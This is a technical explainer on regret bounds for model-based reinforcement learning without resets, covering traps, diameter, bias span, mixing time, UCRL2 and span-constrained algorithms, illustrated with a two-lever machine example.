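# Regret bounds for model-based reinforcement learning without repeated resets

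## What regret measures and what a reset does for the learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and yields a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can without knowing beforehand how the environment works. While it is learning, it collects less than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Regret is this shortfall, and a regret bound is a theorem that limits it for every environment in some class.

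Most of these theorems rely on one of two assumptions about mistakes. The first is that somebody regularly resets the agent, which means putting it back in a starting state, as a programmer restarts a video game after each defeat or a technician stands a fallen robot on its feet. The second is that the agent can get from any state to any other by its own actions, so a mistake sets it back no further than the trip to recover. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that neither assumption suits a spacecraft or a surgical robot, at least where no simulation is faithful enough to train in. Under the first, the agent may make many fatal mistakes during training, and under the second, no mistake is fatal. Without either assumption, what a learner can guarantee depends on how much damage a single mistake can do, and several of the field's basic definitions measure that damage.

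### The environment, and a machine with two levers

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and a fixed probability distribution over the next state. That distribution does not depend on how the agent reached the current state. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its gain is its long-run average reward per step.

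A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the estimate. The simplest way to do this is to count how often each action led from each state to each other state, treat the frequencies as the true probabilities, and compute the best policy for the resulting model. Zurek and Chen (2024) call this the plug-in approach in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*.

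A very small MDP illustrates most of the difficulty. A machine is either up or down, and while it is up, the learner can pull one of two levers. The safe lever gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the machine up. The other, untested lever gives a reward of 1 and either never breaks the machine (the good world) or breaks it every time (the bad world). A broken machine gives no reward and restarts with probability 1/D at each step, where D > 1, so it stays down for D steps on average. The learner knows all of this except which world it is in, so the two worlds make up its hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible.

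In the good world, the best policy always pulls the untested lever and has a gain of 1. In the bad world, that policy would collect 1, wait D steps and repeat, for a gain of 1/(D + 1). The safe lever is better there, with a gain of 1/2.

### Regret, and why slow growth means learning

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret after T steps as T times the gain of the best policy, minus the reward the learner actually collected. A learner that never touches the untested lever has no regret in the bad world and a regret of T/2 in the good one. A learner that pulls it once, at the first step, and then acts on what it saw has no regret in the good world. In the bad world it collects 1 and then waits D steps on average for nothing. The safe lever would have paid (D + 1)/2 over the same D + 1 steps, so the expected loss from the one test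 is

(D + 1)/2 − 1 = (D − 1)/2.

With D = 1,000, the loss is just under 500. That is a lot for one pull of a lever, but it does not grow with T. Over a million steps, it averages about 0.0005 per step.

How fast regret grows with the number of steps, T, shows whether the learner is learning. When regret grows more slowly than T ("sublinear" regret, such as regret proportional to the square root of T), regret divided by T goes to zero, so the learner's average reward approaches the gain of the best policy. When regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing a fixed amount of reward per step on average, however long it has been running. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed sublinear regret on it. An algorithm can meet this definition and still make mistakes forever, provided they become rare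 enough or the reward they lose becomes small enough.

Papers differ on which policy they compare the learner with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses whichever policy collects the most reward over the given number of steps, and that policy may behave oddly near the end. In the bad world, it pulls the safe lever until the last step and then pulls the other one, earning an extra 1/2 because no steps remain for the breakage to affect. Auer and colleagues note that the two benchmarks differ in expectation by at most the order of the time it takes to cross the environment, which does not grow with T. As long as that time is finite, the choice of benchmark does not affect whether regret is sublinear.

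Some results use discounted regret instead. The learner runs forever, and each step's reward counts γ (gamma) times as much as the previous step's, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the total between 0 and 1, and defines regret as the best achievable expected total minus the learner's. Learning means that regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For the machine in the bad world, a test at the first step lowers the total by about (1 − γ)(D − 1)/2 once the horizon is much longer than D, and this loss does go to zero.

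Both kinds of regret are defined for a single environment, and a worst-case bound has to hold in every environment of the class. Bayesian regret is the average over environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the prior gives the bad world probability q, testing at once has a Bayesian regret of at most q(D − 1)/2 and never testing has (1 − q)T/2, so the test is worth making when T is large compared with D. The Bayesian criterion is easier to meet, though the gap is modest for a short list of hypotheses. Kosoy observes that a Bayesian bound for N equally likely hypotheses gives a worst-case bound that is larger by a further factor of N, because no single regret is negative and so none can exceed N times the average.

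### What the reset does

Suppose somebody now repairs the machine every H steps. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the general form of this arrangement, the finite-horizon MDP. After every H steps the state is redrawn from a starting distribution, and the policy may depend on the number of steps taken in the current episode. An episode is the stretch between two resets. (In problems without resets, the word means the stretch between two changes of the learner's policy.) A finite-horizon MDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose state includes the step number within the episode.

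Resets do, however, greatly reduce the loss from a mistake. A learner that breaks the machine on the first step of an episode waits only until the repair or the reset, whichever comes first. Even if the repair doesn't come during the episode, the learner has earned 1 where the safe lever would have yielded H/2, so it loses at most H/2 − 1. With D = 1,000 and H = 20, the expected loss from one test falls from 499.5 to about 9, and increasing D further would barely change it. A learner that keeps track of the time step does better still by testing on the last step of the episode, where it earns 1 instead of 1/2 and the reset then restores the machine.

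One test is enough here because the lever is deterministic. If the lever broke the machine on one pull in a hundred, the learner would need many pulls to find out, and it would lose reward with each breakage. So the reset both limits the loss from an error and returns the learner to the state where the next experiment can start.

### Heaven or Hell

Without resets, the loss depends only on D, which can be arbitrarily large. If D is infinite, a broken machine stays broken. Pulling the untested lever then leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a single payout followed by a reward of 0 forever. An action is a trap if nothing the learner does later can undo the long-run loss it causes, so the lever is a trap in the bad world.

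No learner can have low regret in both worlds. The proof takes two steps.

1. Let N be the step at which the learner first pulls the untested lever, with N = T + 1 if it never does. Until then the two worlds look identical, so N has the same distribution in both.
2. In the good world the learner has lost 1/2 on each of N − 1 safe pulls, and in the bad world it gains 1/2 at step N and loses 1/2 on each of the T − N steps after it. The two regrets add up to at least (N − 1)/2 + (T − N − 1)/2 = (T − 2)/2, so in expectation one of them is at least (T − 2)/4.

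The bound grows in proportion to T. Timing the test cleverly does not help, since N cancels out of the sum. A learner that tosses a coin at the first step to decide between testing at once and never testing comes within 1/2 of the bound in both worlds. Averaging over a prior does not make regret sublinear either. If the prior gives the bad world probability q, the Bayesian regret is at least min(q, 1 − q)(T − 1)/2 − 1/2, where the subtracted 1/2 is the most a learner can gain by breaking the machine on the last step. A prior that gives the trap one chance in a thousand makes the loss per step small, about 0.0005 for the learner that tests at once, but this loss does not shrink as T grows.

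The argument is old and has several versions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits it to Hutter (2005) and describes two actions, one leading to reward 0 forever and the other to reward 1 forever, with the actions swapped in a second environment. In Kosoy's version, the agent can stay where it is and receive reward 1 or fall into a state with reward 0, and a second environment again swaps the actions. The name "Heaven or Hell" comes from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), who say that the agent cannot neglect an unexplored action, because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk trying it either. The machine differs from all of these in having a safe lever with a known reward of 1/2 per step. This lever does not solve the learner's problem, because pulling it still yields 1/2 per step less than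 heaven.

Any positive result therefore requires an assumption that either rules out one of the two worlds or limits the loss from the mistake. Periodic resets do this, as does assuming that the agent can always recover. Other work gives the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid the trap, or a teacher it can ask.

Some definitions of regret also avoid the problem of irreversible errors, by comparing the learner with the best policy from its current state rather than from the start. A learner that has permanently broken the machine then has no further regret, since every policy earns 0 from that state. Plaut and colleagues count this among the assumptions that every error is recoverable. It can fairly be called a reset on paper, because each new comparison ignores whatever happened before. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to have sublinear regret in this sense, over sufficiently general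 classes, enter every trap they encounter because they include a phase of random exploration. A theorem that establishes "sublinear regret" without naming the comparator may therefore guarantee very little about safety.

### Four measures of the way back

Environments in which the agent can eventually return lie between those that reset every H steps and those like the machine that stays broken forever. An MDP is communicating if for any two states some policy gets from the first to the second with probability 1. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) define its diameter as the number D such that for any pair of states some policy moves from one to the other in at most D steps on average. The policy can differ for each pair, and the diameter is the average time the fastest policy takes for the pair where that time is longest. In the bad world, going from up to down takes one step and going from down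 to up takes D on average, so the machine's diameter is D, which is why the restart probability is written with that letter. Auer and colleagues explain that the diameter matters because exploring may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP from which it needs about D steps to return. The regret bound of their algorithm, UCRL2, grows in proportion to D.

In the good world the diameter is infinite, because no policy takes the machine from up to down. This does no harm, and the good world still meets a weaker condition called weakly communicating. In a weakly communicating MDP, the states fall into two groups. The agent can get from any state in the first group to any other in that group, and it eventually leaves the second group for good under every policy. States of the second kind are common in practice. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in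 Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem whose usual state space includes combinations of position and speed that the car cannot physically reach.

The bias span measures how much worse it can be to start in one state than in another, in units of reward instead of time. The bias of a state under a policy is the total reward the policy collects from that state in excess of its gain at each step. If the running total keeps oscillating, the definition uses an average of it. Fruit and colleagues describe the difference in bias between two states as the advantage of starting in one rather than the other. The span is the largest such difference, taken under an optimal policy unless stated otherwise. In the bad world, the optimal policy pulls the safe lever. Starting from down, it forgoes a reward of 1/2 per step for D steps on average,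 so the span is D/2. In the good world, the optimal policy forgoes 1 per step, so the span is D.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter. An agent in a poor state can take the fastest route to a good one and then act as if it had started there, so it loses at most the gain for each step of the trip. The span is therefore at most the gain of the best policy times the diameter, and the machine in the bad world reaches this limit. The two measures can still differ greatly. Fruit and colleagues construct a family of two-state MDPs in which one action leads to a better state with probability ε. For any ε above 0, the diameter and the span are both 1/ε. At ε = 0, the diameter is infinite and the span is 1/2.

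The mixing time is defined for a single policy and measures how soon the starting state stops mattering. Zurek and Chen define it as the number of steps after which the distribution over states, from any starting state, is within 1/2 of the policy's long-run distribution in L1 distance. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) uses an older convention based on hitting times, so comparing figures from different papers requires some care. Under the safe lever, a machine that starts down is still down after t steps with probability (1 − 1/D)^t. The L1 distance is twice that probability and falls to 1/2 after about 1.4 D steps.

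A policy can mix quickly and still perform badly. In the bad world, the policy that always pulls the breaking lever mixes in a single step when D is at least 3, because the machine is nearly always down wherever it started. Results that rely on mixing usually require a single bound on the mixing times of all policies, called the uniform mixing time. Zurek and Chen show that the span is at most three times the uniform mixing time.

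### From an error in the model to a loss of reward

Recovery time also enters by a second route, which concerns the quality of the model more than the cost of experiments. Fix a policy and suppose the learner knows the rewards. Write P for the true transition probabilities and g for the policy's true gain, and write P′, g′ and h′ for the transition probabilities, the gain and the bias in the estimated model. Assume that g′ is the same from every starting state. The bias then satisfies, in each state s, the identity

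g′ + h′(s) = r(s) + Σ P′(t | s) h′(t),

where r(s) is the reward the policy earns in s and the sum runs over all next states t. Average both sides over s, weighting each state by the share of time v(s) that the policy spends there in the true environment. The average of r(s) is the true gain g. The average of h′ over current states equals its average over next states, provided the next states come from the true probabilities P, because in the long run the same states pass through both positions. Rearranging gives

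g − g′ = Σ v(s) Σ [P(t | s) − P′(t | s)] h′(t).

This is the average-reward form of the simulation lemma. Zurek and Chen prove it with the roles of the two models swapped and describe the technique as well known.

One more step turns the identity into a bound. For each s, both P and P′ sum to 1, so adding a constant to h′ changes nothing. Choose the constant so that h′ runs from minus half its span to plus half its span. No inner sum can then exceed half the span times the L1 distance between P and P′ in that state, and so

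|g − g′| ≤ ½ × (largest L1 error of the transition probabilities) × (span of h′).

The span here is the span of the policy under study in the estimated model, so the learner can compute it without knowing the true environment. The learner has to estimate the L1 error from data.

When a transition probability in the agent's model is wrong, the agent sometimes lands in a state it did not plan for. Each time, it loses the difference in value between the expected state and the actual one. If the worse state takes long to leave, that difference is roughly the reward the agent misses on the way back. The same statistical error therefore does much more harm in an environment where recovery is slow than in one where it is quick.

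A variant of the machine illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose the untested lever breaks the machine with probability p at each pull, while the learner's model assumes it never does and is right about everything else. The L1 error is 2p, the span in the model is D, and the bound allows a loss of pD in gain. The model predicts a gain of 1, but the true gain is 1/(1 + pD). With p = 0.001 and D = 10, the learner loses about one per cent of its income. With the same p and D = 1,000, it loses half, and pulling the untested lever earns no more than pulling the safe one would. As D goes to infinity, the gain falls to zero for any positive p, however small. The formula does not cover this limit, because the model's gain then depends on the starting state and the assumption behind the formula fails.

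*Learning Optimal Admission Control in Partially Observable Queueing Networks* (2023) shows that, in general, the span of a fixed policy's cumulative reward is at most the largest reward times a diameter specific to that policy. This diameter depends on how long the policy itself takes to travel between states, which may be much longer than the fastest route takes.

With discounting, the horizon replaces the span in the bound. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the standard discounted lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's value by γ/(2(1 − γ)²) times the L1 error, for known rewards of at most 1. If the total discounted reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the factor becomes γ/(2(1 − γ)), half the horizon or slightly less. For p = 0.001, D = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is about 0.10. The actual loss is about 0.08 for a machine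 that starts in working order, although the policy loses 0.50 in the long run. A horizon of 100 steps leaves out most of a 1,000-step repair, so a short horizon reduces the measured loss much as a reset would. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that no bound linear in the model error can improve on the standard one as the error goes to zero, but that the standard bound is looser than necessary for large errors or long horizons.

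All of this concerns a fixed policy, but a model-based learner picks the policy that looks best in its model. It can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. Its loss of gain is at most the sum of these two errors, and the bound applies to each separately.

Recovery time matters even to a learner that never has to make its own way back, as Zurek and Chen's setting shows. They give the learner a simulator that samples the outcome of any action in any state on request, which is a stronger aid than any reset. A version of the plug-in approach then needs SAD/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within ε of the best gain, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Earlier lower bounds show that no method can improve on this in general. The factor D remains because a small error in the model still does more harm where the way back is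 long.

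## UCRL2: a regret bound that grows with the time needed to return

Until about 2000, guarantees for learning in a general MDP either held only in the limit of infinitely many steps or gave the learner extra help. The closest earlier result, by Fiechter, let the agent reset at any time. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) removed the need for resets and bounded the number of steps an agent needs to earn close to the best average reward. This bound depends on a mixing time. Auer and colleagues later used the diameter D instead, and their algorithm, UCRL2, assumes only that D is finite.

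### E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), classifies states as known or unknown. In an unknown state, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there. The state becomes known once the learner has tried each action often enough to estimate its effects reliably. From a known state, the learner computes two plans using a model that treats all unknown states as one. One plan maximizes reward within the known states, and the other maximizes the chance of leaving them.

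At least one of these plans is always worth following. If the best policy would earn clearly more reward over the next stretch of steps than any plan confined to known states, it must earn the difference in unknown states. It therefore has a fair chance of leaving the known states, and the plan designed to leave them has at least as good a chance. Each departure adds data about an unknown state, so the learner cannot explore forever.

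*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. In its model, every action the learner has not yet tried often enough gives the highest possible reward forever. This is a simple form of optimism, which means acting as if the best environment consistent with the data were the true one. Apart from estimation errors, the model never undervalues the best policy, and it matches the real environment until the learner takes an unfamiliar action. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner whose average reward falls short of the best by α must therefore have a probability of at least α of taking an unfamiliar action. So the learner either gets nearly the best average reward or learns something new, though it cannot tell in advance which.

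The mixing time in both results is the number of steps after which a policy's average reward stays within ε of its gain, wherever it started. For example, suppose the machine from the previous section starts broken in the bad world, with D = 100. The safe lever's average reward then takes about 500 steps to get within 0.1 of its gain of 1/2, because the 100 idle steps must first shrink to a fifth of the total. Auer and colleagues note that this mixing time can be as large as D/ε.

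The resulting bounds are polynomial but very large. Kearns and Singh's bound grows with the fifth power of the mixing time, so doubling the mixing time multiplies the bound by 32. They say they made no serious attempt to reduce it. In R-max, the learner treats an action in a given state as familiar only after about (4Sτ/ε)³ tries, where τ is the mixing time. For the machine, with τ = 500 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 trillion tries. Auer and colleagues calculate that guarantees of this kind give regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

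Both algorithms also take the mixing time as an input. A learner that does not know it can guess 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, but it never finds out when to stop. Brafman and Tennenholtz concede that the guess eventually becomes exponentially larger than the true value, and planning then takes exponentially long. They do not consider this serious, because the learner performs well for an exponentially long time before then.

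Traps are a bigger limitation. When the long-run reward depends on the starting state, both papers compare the learner with what a policy earns from its worst starting state. If a machine can break and never restart, the worst starting state is the broken one and the benchmark is 0, so even a learner that breaks the machine immediately meets it. Kearns and Singh remark that a long-run average lets a learner recover from its "youthful mistakes", but this is true only where the agent can get back to a good state.

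### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2 takes as input the number of states S, the number of actions A, and the probability δ with which its guarantee may fail. It does not need D or any mixing time. It then repeats four steps.

1. **Count.** The learner records how often it has taken each action in each state, what reward it received and where the action led. An action in a particular state is called a state-action pair. Let n be the number of times the learner has tried a given pair before the current step t.
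2. **Find the plausible environments.** An environment counts as plausible if, for every pair, its transition probabilities lie within an L1 distance of √(14 S log(2At/δ)/n) of the observed frequencies, and its mean reward lies in a similar interval around the observed average. (Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise, and n counts as 1 for an untried pair.)
3. **Plan optimistically.** Among all plausible environments and all policies, the learner picks the combination with the highest gain.
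4. **Act until a count doubles.** The learner follows this policy until it has tried some pair as often in the current episode as in all earlier episodes together. An untried pair ends the episode after one try. The learner then updates its estimates and makes a new plan.

The intervals in step 2 are wide. With two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the permitted distance at step 1,000 is still 2 for a state-action pair that the learner has tried 79 times. No two distributions are further apart than that, so 79 tries don't rule out any distribution. The distance then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tries. Because the intervals are so wide, the true environment falls outside the plausible set at step t with probability less than δ/(15t⁶).

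Step 3 looks hopeless at first, because there are infinitely many plausible environments. Auer and colleagues handle it by treating the choice of environment as part of the choice of action. Ordinary value iteration computes the best total reward over one step, then two steps, then three, working backwards. Their extended value iteration does the same with one more maximum:

u′(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s, a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(x) u(x) ].

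Here u(x) is the best total from state x with i steps left, u′(s) is the best total from s with i + 1 steps left, and r̃ is the highest plausible reward. The inner maximum is easy to compute. The learner shifts as much probability as the interval permits onto the state with the highest u and takes the same amount from the states with the lowest. One round needs on the order of S²A operations. The iteration stops once u grows by nearly the same amount in every state, with a tolerance of 1/√t. The resulting gain is then within 1/√t of the highest plausible one. (A different family of algorithms draws a plausible model at random instead of searching for the best one.)

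### Where the diameter enters the proof

The proof starts from the identity for the gain and bias of a policy that the previous section used for the simulation lemma. Write g̃, h and P̃ for the gain, the bias and the transition probabilities of the learner's policy in its optimistic model, and P for the true probabilities. Leave errors in the rewards aside, since they add only smaller terms. If the true environment is plausible, the optimistic gain is at least the best true gain, apart from the 1/√t of tolerance. A step in state s with reward r(s) then adds at most g̃ − r(s) to the regret. If s′ is the state that actually comes next, this difference equals

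Σ [P̃(x | s) − P(x | s)] h(x) + [Σ P(x | s) h(x) − h(s′)] + [h(s′) − h(s)].

The first term is the error of the model. The second is the difference between the expected next state and the one that occurred, which is due to chance and averages to zero. The third cancels between consecutive steps within an episode, so only the difference in bias between the episode's last and first states remains.

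All three terms are proportional to the span of h, which is at most D, the diameter of the real environment. Although h belongs to an imaginary environment, the previous section's argument that an agent in a poor state can take the fastest route to a good one still applies, because the true transition probabilities are among the plausible ones used in the optimistic calculation.

The rest is addition.

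- Model error costs at most D√(14 S log(2AT/δ)/n) at each step. If the learner updated n at every step, the sum of 1/√n over N visits to a pair would be about 2√N. With the doubling rule it is at most (√2 + 1)√N. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the learner visits them equally often, which gives (√2 + 1)√(SAT). Multiplied out, this part comes to about 9 DS√(AT log(2AT/δ)), and it dominates the bound.
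- Luck costs at most D√(2.5 T log(8T/δ)), except with a small probability.
- The changes of plan cost at most D each. There are at most SA log₂(8T/(SA)) of them once T is at least SA, because a count that keeps doubling soon exceeds T.

After some generous rounding, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T > 1,

regret ≤ 34 DS √(AT log(T/δ)).

### How the doubling rule replaces the reset

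A learner loses reward when it changes plan partway. It may have spent 50 steps travelling towards a state that was valuable under the old plan but is worth little under the new one. A learner halfway between two promising states might turn round each time the evidence shifted slightly, and reach neither. The proof allows a loss of up to D for each change of plan, so if the learner replanned at every step, the proof would allow a loss of up to D per step and the bound would be useless.

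The doubling rule keeps the number of plan changes small. With two states and two actions, the learner makes at most 123 plans in a billion steps, and for D = 100 the changes reduce its total reward by at most about 12,400. Waiting to replan also does little harm to the quality of the plan, because no count more than doubles during an episode. The permitted error is therefore at most about √2 times what it would be with the newest data.

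In a finite-horizon problem, the environment resets the agent at the end of each episode. UCRL2 decides when to end its own episodes and starts each new one in its current state. If that state is bad, the learner has to find its own way back and loses reward along the way. The doubling rule can therefore replace the reset only if D is finite. Otherwise, a single trip back may take all the remaining time, so limiting the number of trips is not enough to limit regret.

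The bound also guarantees nothing in some harmless environments, such as the good world of the machine, where D is infinite. Auer and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm itself cannot handle states that no policy reaches. It keeps assuming that such a state gives the maximum reward and that some action leads there with a tiny probability, so it can miss the best policy.

### An environment that is hard for every learner

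A better algorithm could reduce the dependence on D but not remove it. Auer and colleagues show this with an environment made of about S/2 pairs of states, with extra actions for moving between pairs. Each pair has one state with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In the reward-1 state, every action leads back to the reward-0 state with probability q = 4/D. In the reward-0 state, ordinary actions lead to the reward-1 state with the same probability q, so the agent spends half its time in each and has a gain of 1/2. A single action in one of the reward-0 states leads to the reward-1 state with probability q + ε instead, and about SA/4 actions could be that better one.

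The better action raises the gain by about ε/(4q), which is εD/16. A small difference in probability has a large effect because each success brings a long spell of reward. The learner needs on the order of q/ε² tries to tell q from q + ε, and it has to check about SA/4 candidates. If ε is around √(SA/(DT)), T steps are not enough. A learner that fails to find the better action loses about εD/16 per step, or on the order of √(DSAT) over T steps.

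With diameter D = 100, ten states, ten actions and a million steps, the better action in the paper's construction succeeds with probability 0.0402 instead of 0.0400. The agent can recover from every mistake in this environment, but it still loses more reward when D is larger.

The theorem states that for S and A of at least 10, D at least 20 log_A S and T at least DSA, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 √(DSAT) in some environment. The printed proof gives only about a quarter of that constant, because its last line has D/4 in place of D and at most S/2 and A/2 in place of S and A. The rate is unaffected. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) uses a similar construction and obtains constants from 0.0152 to 0.0291, depending on how large S, A, D and T are.

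The two bounds are far apart. With S = 40, A = 10, D = 100 and ten trillion steps, Shihab and colleagues prove a lower bound with a constant of 0.02, so any learner has an expected regret of at least 12.6 million in its worst environment. The UCRL2 bound with δ = 0.05 is 7.8 trillion, about 600,000 times as much. The difference in rates, √(DS), accounts for a factor of 63, and the constants and the logarithm account for the rest. Shihab and colleagues warn against using the ratio of the published constants, 34 and 0.015, to measure the gap, because 34 comes from a bound that holds with high probability and includes a logarithm, while 0.015 comes from a bound on expected regret.

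Auer and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound has the right powers of D and S. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same conjecture and gives an intuitive reason for the power of D. A bad decision may reduce future reward by D, but that loss is spread over about D steps. An analysis that assigns a loss of D to every step counts the same loss many times.

Later work supports the conjecture for the diameter D. In *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) replace UCRL2's confidence intervals with ones that account for the observed variance, and prove a bound of order √(DΓSAT), up to logarithmic factors. Γ is the largest number of states to which any one action can lead, which is 2 for the machine. When Γ is this small, their bound matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. Other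 work replaces D with the bias span.

### What the bound says about actual speed

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can have a regret above T. A regret bound therefore conveys nothing until it falls below T, which for UCRL2 requires

T > 34² D² S² A log(T/δ).

For S = 2, A = 2 and D = 100, the factor in front of the logarithm is 92.48 million. With δ = 0.05, the inequality first holds at about 2.27 billion steps. The choice of δ has little effect, and even δ = 1, which would allow the guarantee to fail every time, gives 1.98 billion. The diameter has a much larger effect, with a threshold of about 18 million steps for D = 10 and about 271 billion for D = 1,000. The thresholds are higher still for the machine in the bad world, where the best gain is only 1/2. The regret there cannot exceed T/2, and for D = 100 the bound stays above T/2 until 9.6 billion steps.

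Much of this comes from rounding. Auer and colleagues merge the terms of their proof into a single expression, but the sum of the original terms falls below T at about 175 million steps, 13 times sooner. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) keeps these terms separate in a version of the bound that replaces the diameter with a measure of the reward lost on the trip.

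But even 175 million steps is not an estimate of how long UCRL2 takes to learn, because the bound has to cover every environment with the given S, A and D, including those in which the better action is almost impossible to find. In the machine, it is easy to find. Suppose the learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and the untested lever breaks the machine every time. By a rough calculation from the confidence intervals, about 240 breakages are enough by the billionth step to rule out every plausible model in which the lever is worth pulling. Since the learner changes its plan only when a count has doubled, it may pull the lever up to twice that many times. Each breakage adds 49.5 to the regret on average, so the total regret over a billion steps is between about 12,000 and 24,000, whereas the published bound is 1.48 billion.

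Auer and colleagues also prove a second bound that captures part of this difference. Its main term is 34² D² S² A log(T)/g, where g is the gap in gain between the best and second-best policies. It grows only logarithmically with T, so it eventually falls below the first bound. Fruit and colleagues (2018) point out that UCRL's regret can therefore grow at three different rates in succession. They also prove that if the diameter is infinite, no efficient learner is guaranteed to reach the logarithmic stage without knowing the span in advance.

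Algorithms with similar regret bounds can learn at different speeds. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces UCRL3, whose regret bound scales much like that of the best UCRL2 variant. According to the paper, however, UCRL3's burn-in phase, the early period of high regret before the data begin to narrow the choice of policy, is about a tenth as long as UCRL2's.

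## Bounds set by the bias span or the mixing time

In the good world, where the untested lever never breaks the machine, the diameter and the UCRL2 bound are infinite, but the bias span is only D, the average restart time. Even D overstates the difficulty for a learner that starts with a working machine, since that learner never enters the broken state.

Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* that the span is a better measure than the diameter, because regret depends on how much reward the learner misses during a recovery, not on how many steps the recovery takes. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) give an example in *REGAL* with two states, where the reward per step is 1 − α in one and 1 in the other. One action leads from the worse state to the better one with probability ε, and no action leads back, so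 the diameter is infinite. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, reaching the better state takes 100 steps on average, but the agent loses only 0.1 per step, so the span is 10.

Bartlett and Tewari also define a one-way diameter, which is the longest expected time to reach the state with the highest bias. It is 100 in their example. They prove that the span never exceeds the one-way diameter, which never exceeds the ordinary diameter.

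### Limiting the span of the plan

The proof of the UCRL2 bound relies on a finite diameter to limit the span of the bias in the learner's optimistic model. If some states are unreachable, the diameter is infinite and nothing limits the span. Fruit and colleagues, in their work on non-communicating MDPs, give an example from the video game Breakout, where a picture of an intact brick wall with a single hole in the middle looks like a legitimate state but can't be reached from a full wall.

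Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1/2 per step while it tries to reach such a state, and its model predicts a reward of 1 per step forever once it arrives. If its data are still consistent with a probability p of reaching the state at each step, the model has a gain of 1 and a span of 1/(2p). As the attempts fail, p shrinks and the span grows, but the predicted gain stays at 1, so UCRL2 keeps trying to reach the state forever.

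Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, penalizes such plans. Among the plausible environments, it picks the one with the highest value of

gain − C × span,

and follows the best policy for it. The regret is of order span × S√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. Unfortunately, the right value of C depends on how often the learner will visit each state-action pair in the coming episode, so nobody can run REGAL in this form.

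A variant, REGAL.C, takes an upper bound H on the true span as input and discards every environment whose span exceeds H. This keeps the true environment, so the predicted gain is still at least the best true gain. In the example above with H = 100, the learner drops its plan as soon as the data push p below 1/200.

Another variant, REGAL.D, was meant to work without H. It guesses the length of each episode and doubles the guess when it is too short. Fruit and colleagues found an error in its proof, which replaces the actual number of steps with the guessed number in a subtracted term. The actual number is never larger than the guess, so the inequality goes in the wrong direction. They tried to repair the proof and failed.

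There was also no known way to compute REGAL.C's plan. SCAL, by Fruit and colleagues, solves a slightly easier problem. It considers all plausible environments but only policies that have the same gain from every state and a span of at most c. Its planner runs the usual optimistic value iteration, but after each round it lowers any value more than c above the lowest value to the lowest value plus c. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) applies the same truncation to problems with continuous states. SCAL's regret is of order min(D, c)√(ΓSAT), where Γ is again the largest number of states to which one action can lead.

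This guarantee requires c to be at least the true span. A smaller c can exclude the best policy, as in a two-state example from the SCAL paper. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 1/2, staying in the second gives 1, and moving between them gives 0. The best policy moves to the second state and stays there, with a gain of 1 and a span of 1. With c = 0.8, the best permitted policy leaves the second state with probability 1/9 at each step, only to limit the span, and has a gain of 0.8. No permitted deterministic policy has a gain above 1/2.

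TUCRL, an algorithm by Fruit and colleagues for non-communicating MDPs, does not need c. It treats a transition to an unvisited state as impossible once the learner has tried the state-action pair more than about √(t/(SA)) times without seeing that transition. With ten states and two actions, this threshold is 224 tries at step one million. The regret bound then contains the diameter of the reachable part of the environment instead of the diameter of the whole. TUCRL needs no prior knowledge, but this diameter still measures steps rather than lost reward.

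### From the span to its square root

The regret bounds of REGAL.C and SCAL grow linearly with the span, whereas the lower bound for UCRL2 grows with the square root of the diameter. In the environments used to prove that lower bound, the diameter and the span differ by a constant factor, so the bound also holds with the span in place of the diameter.

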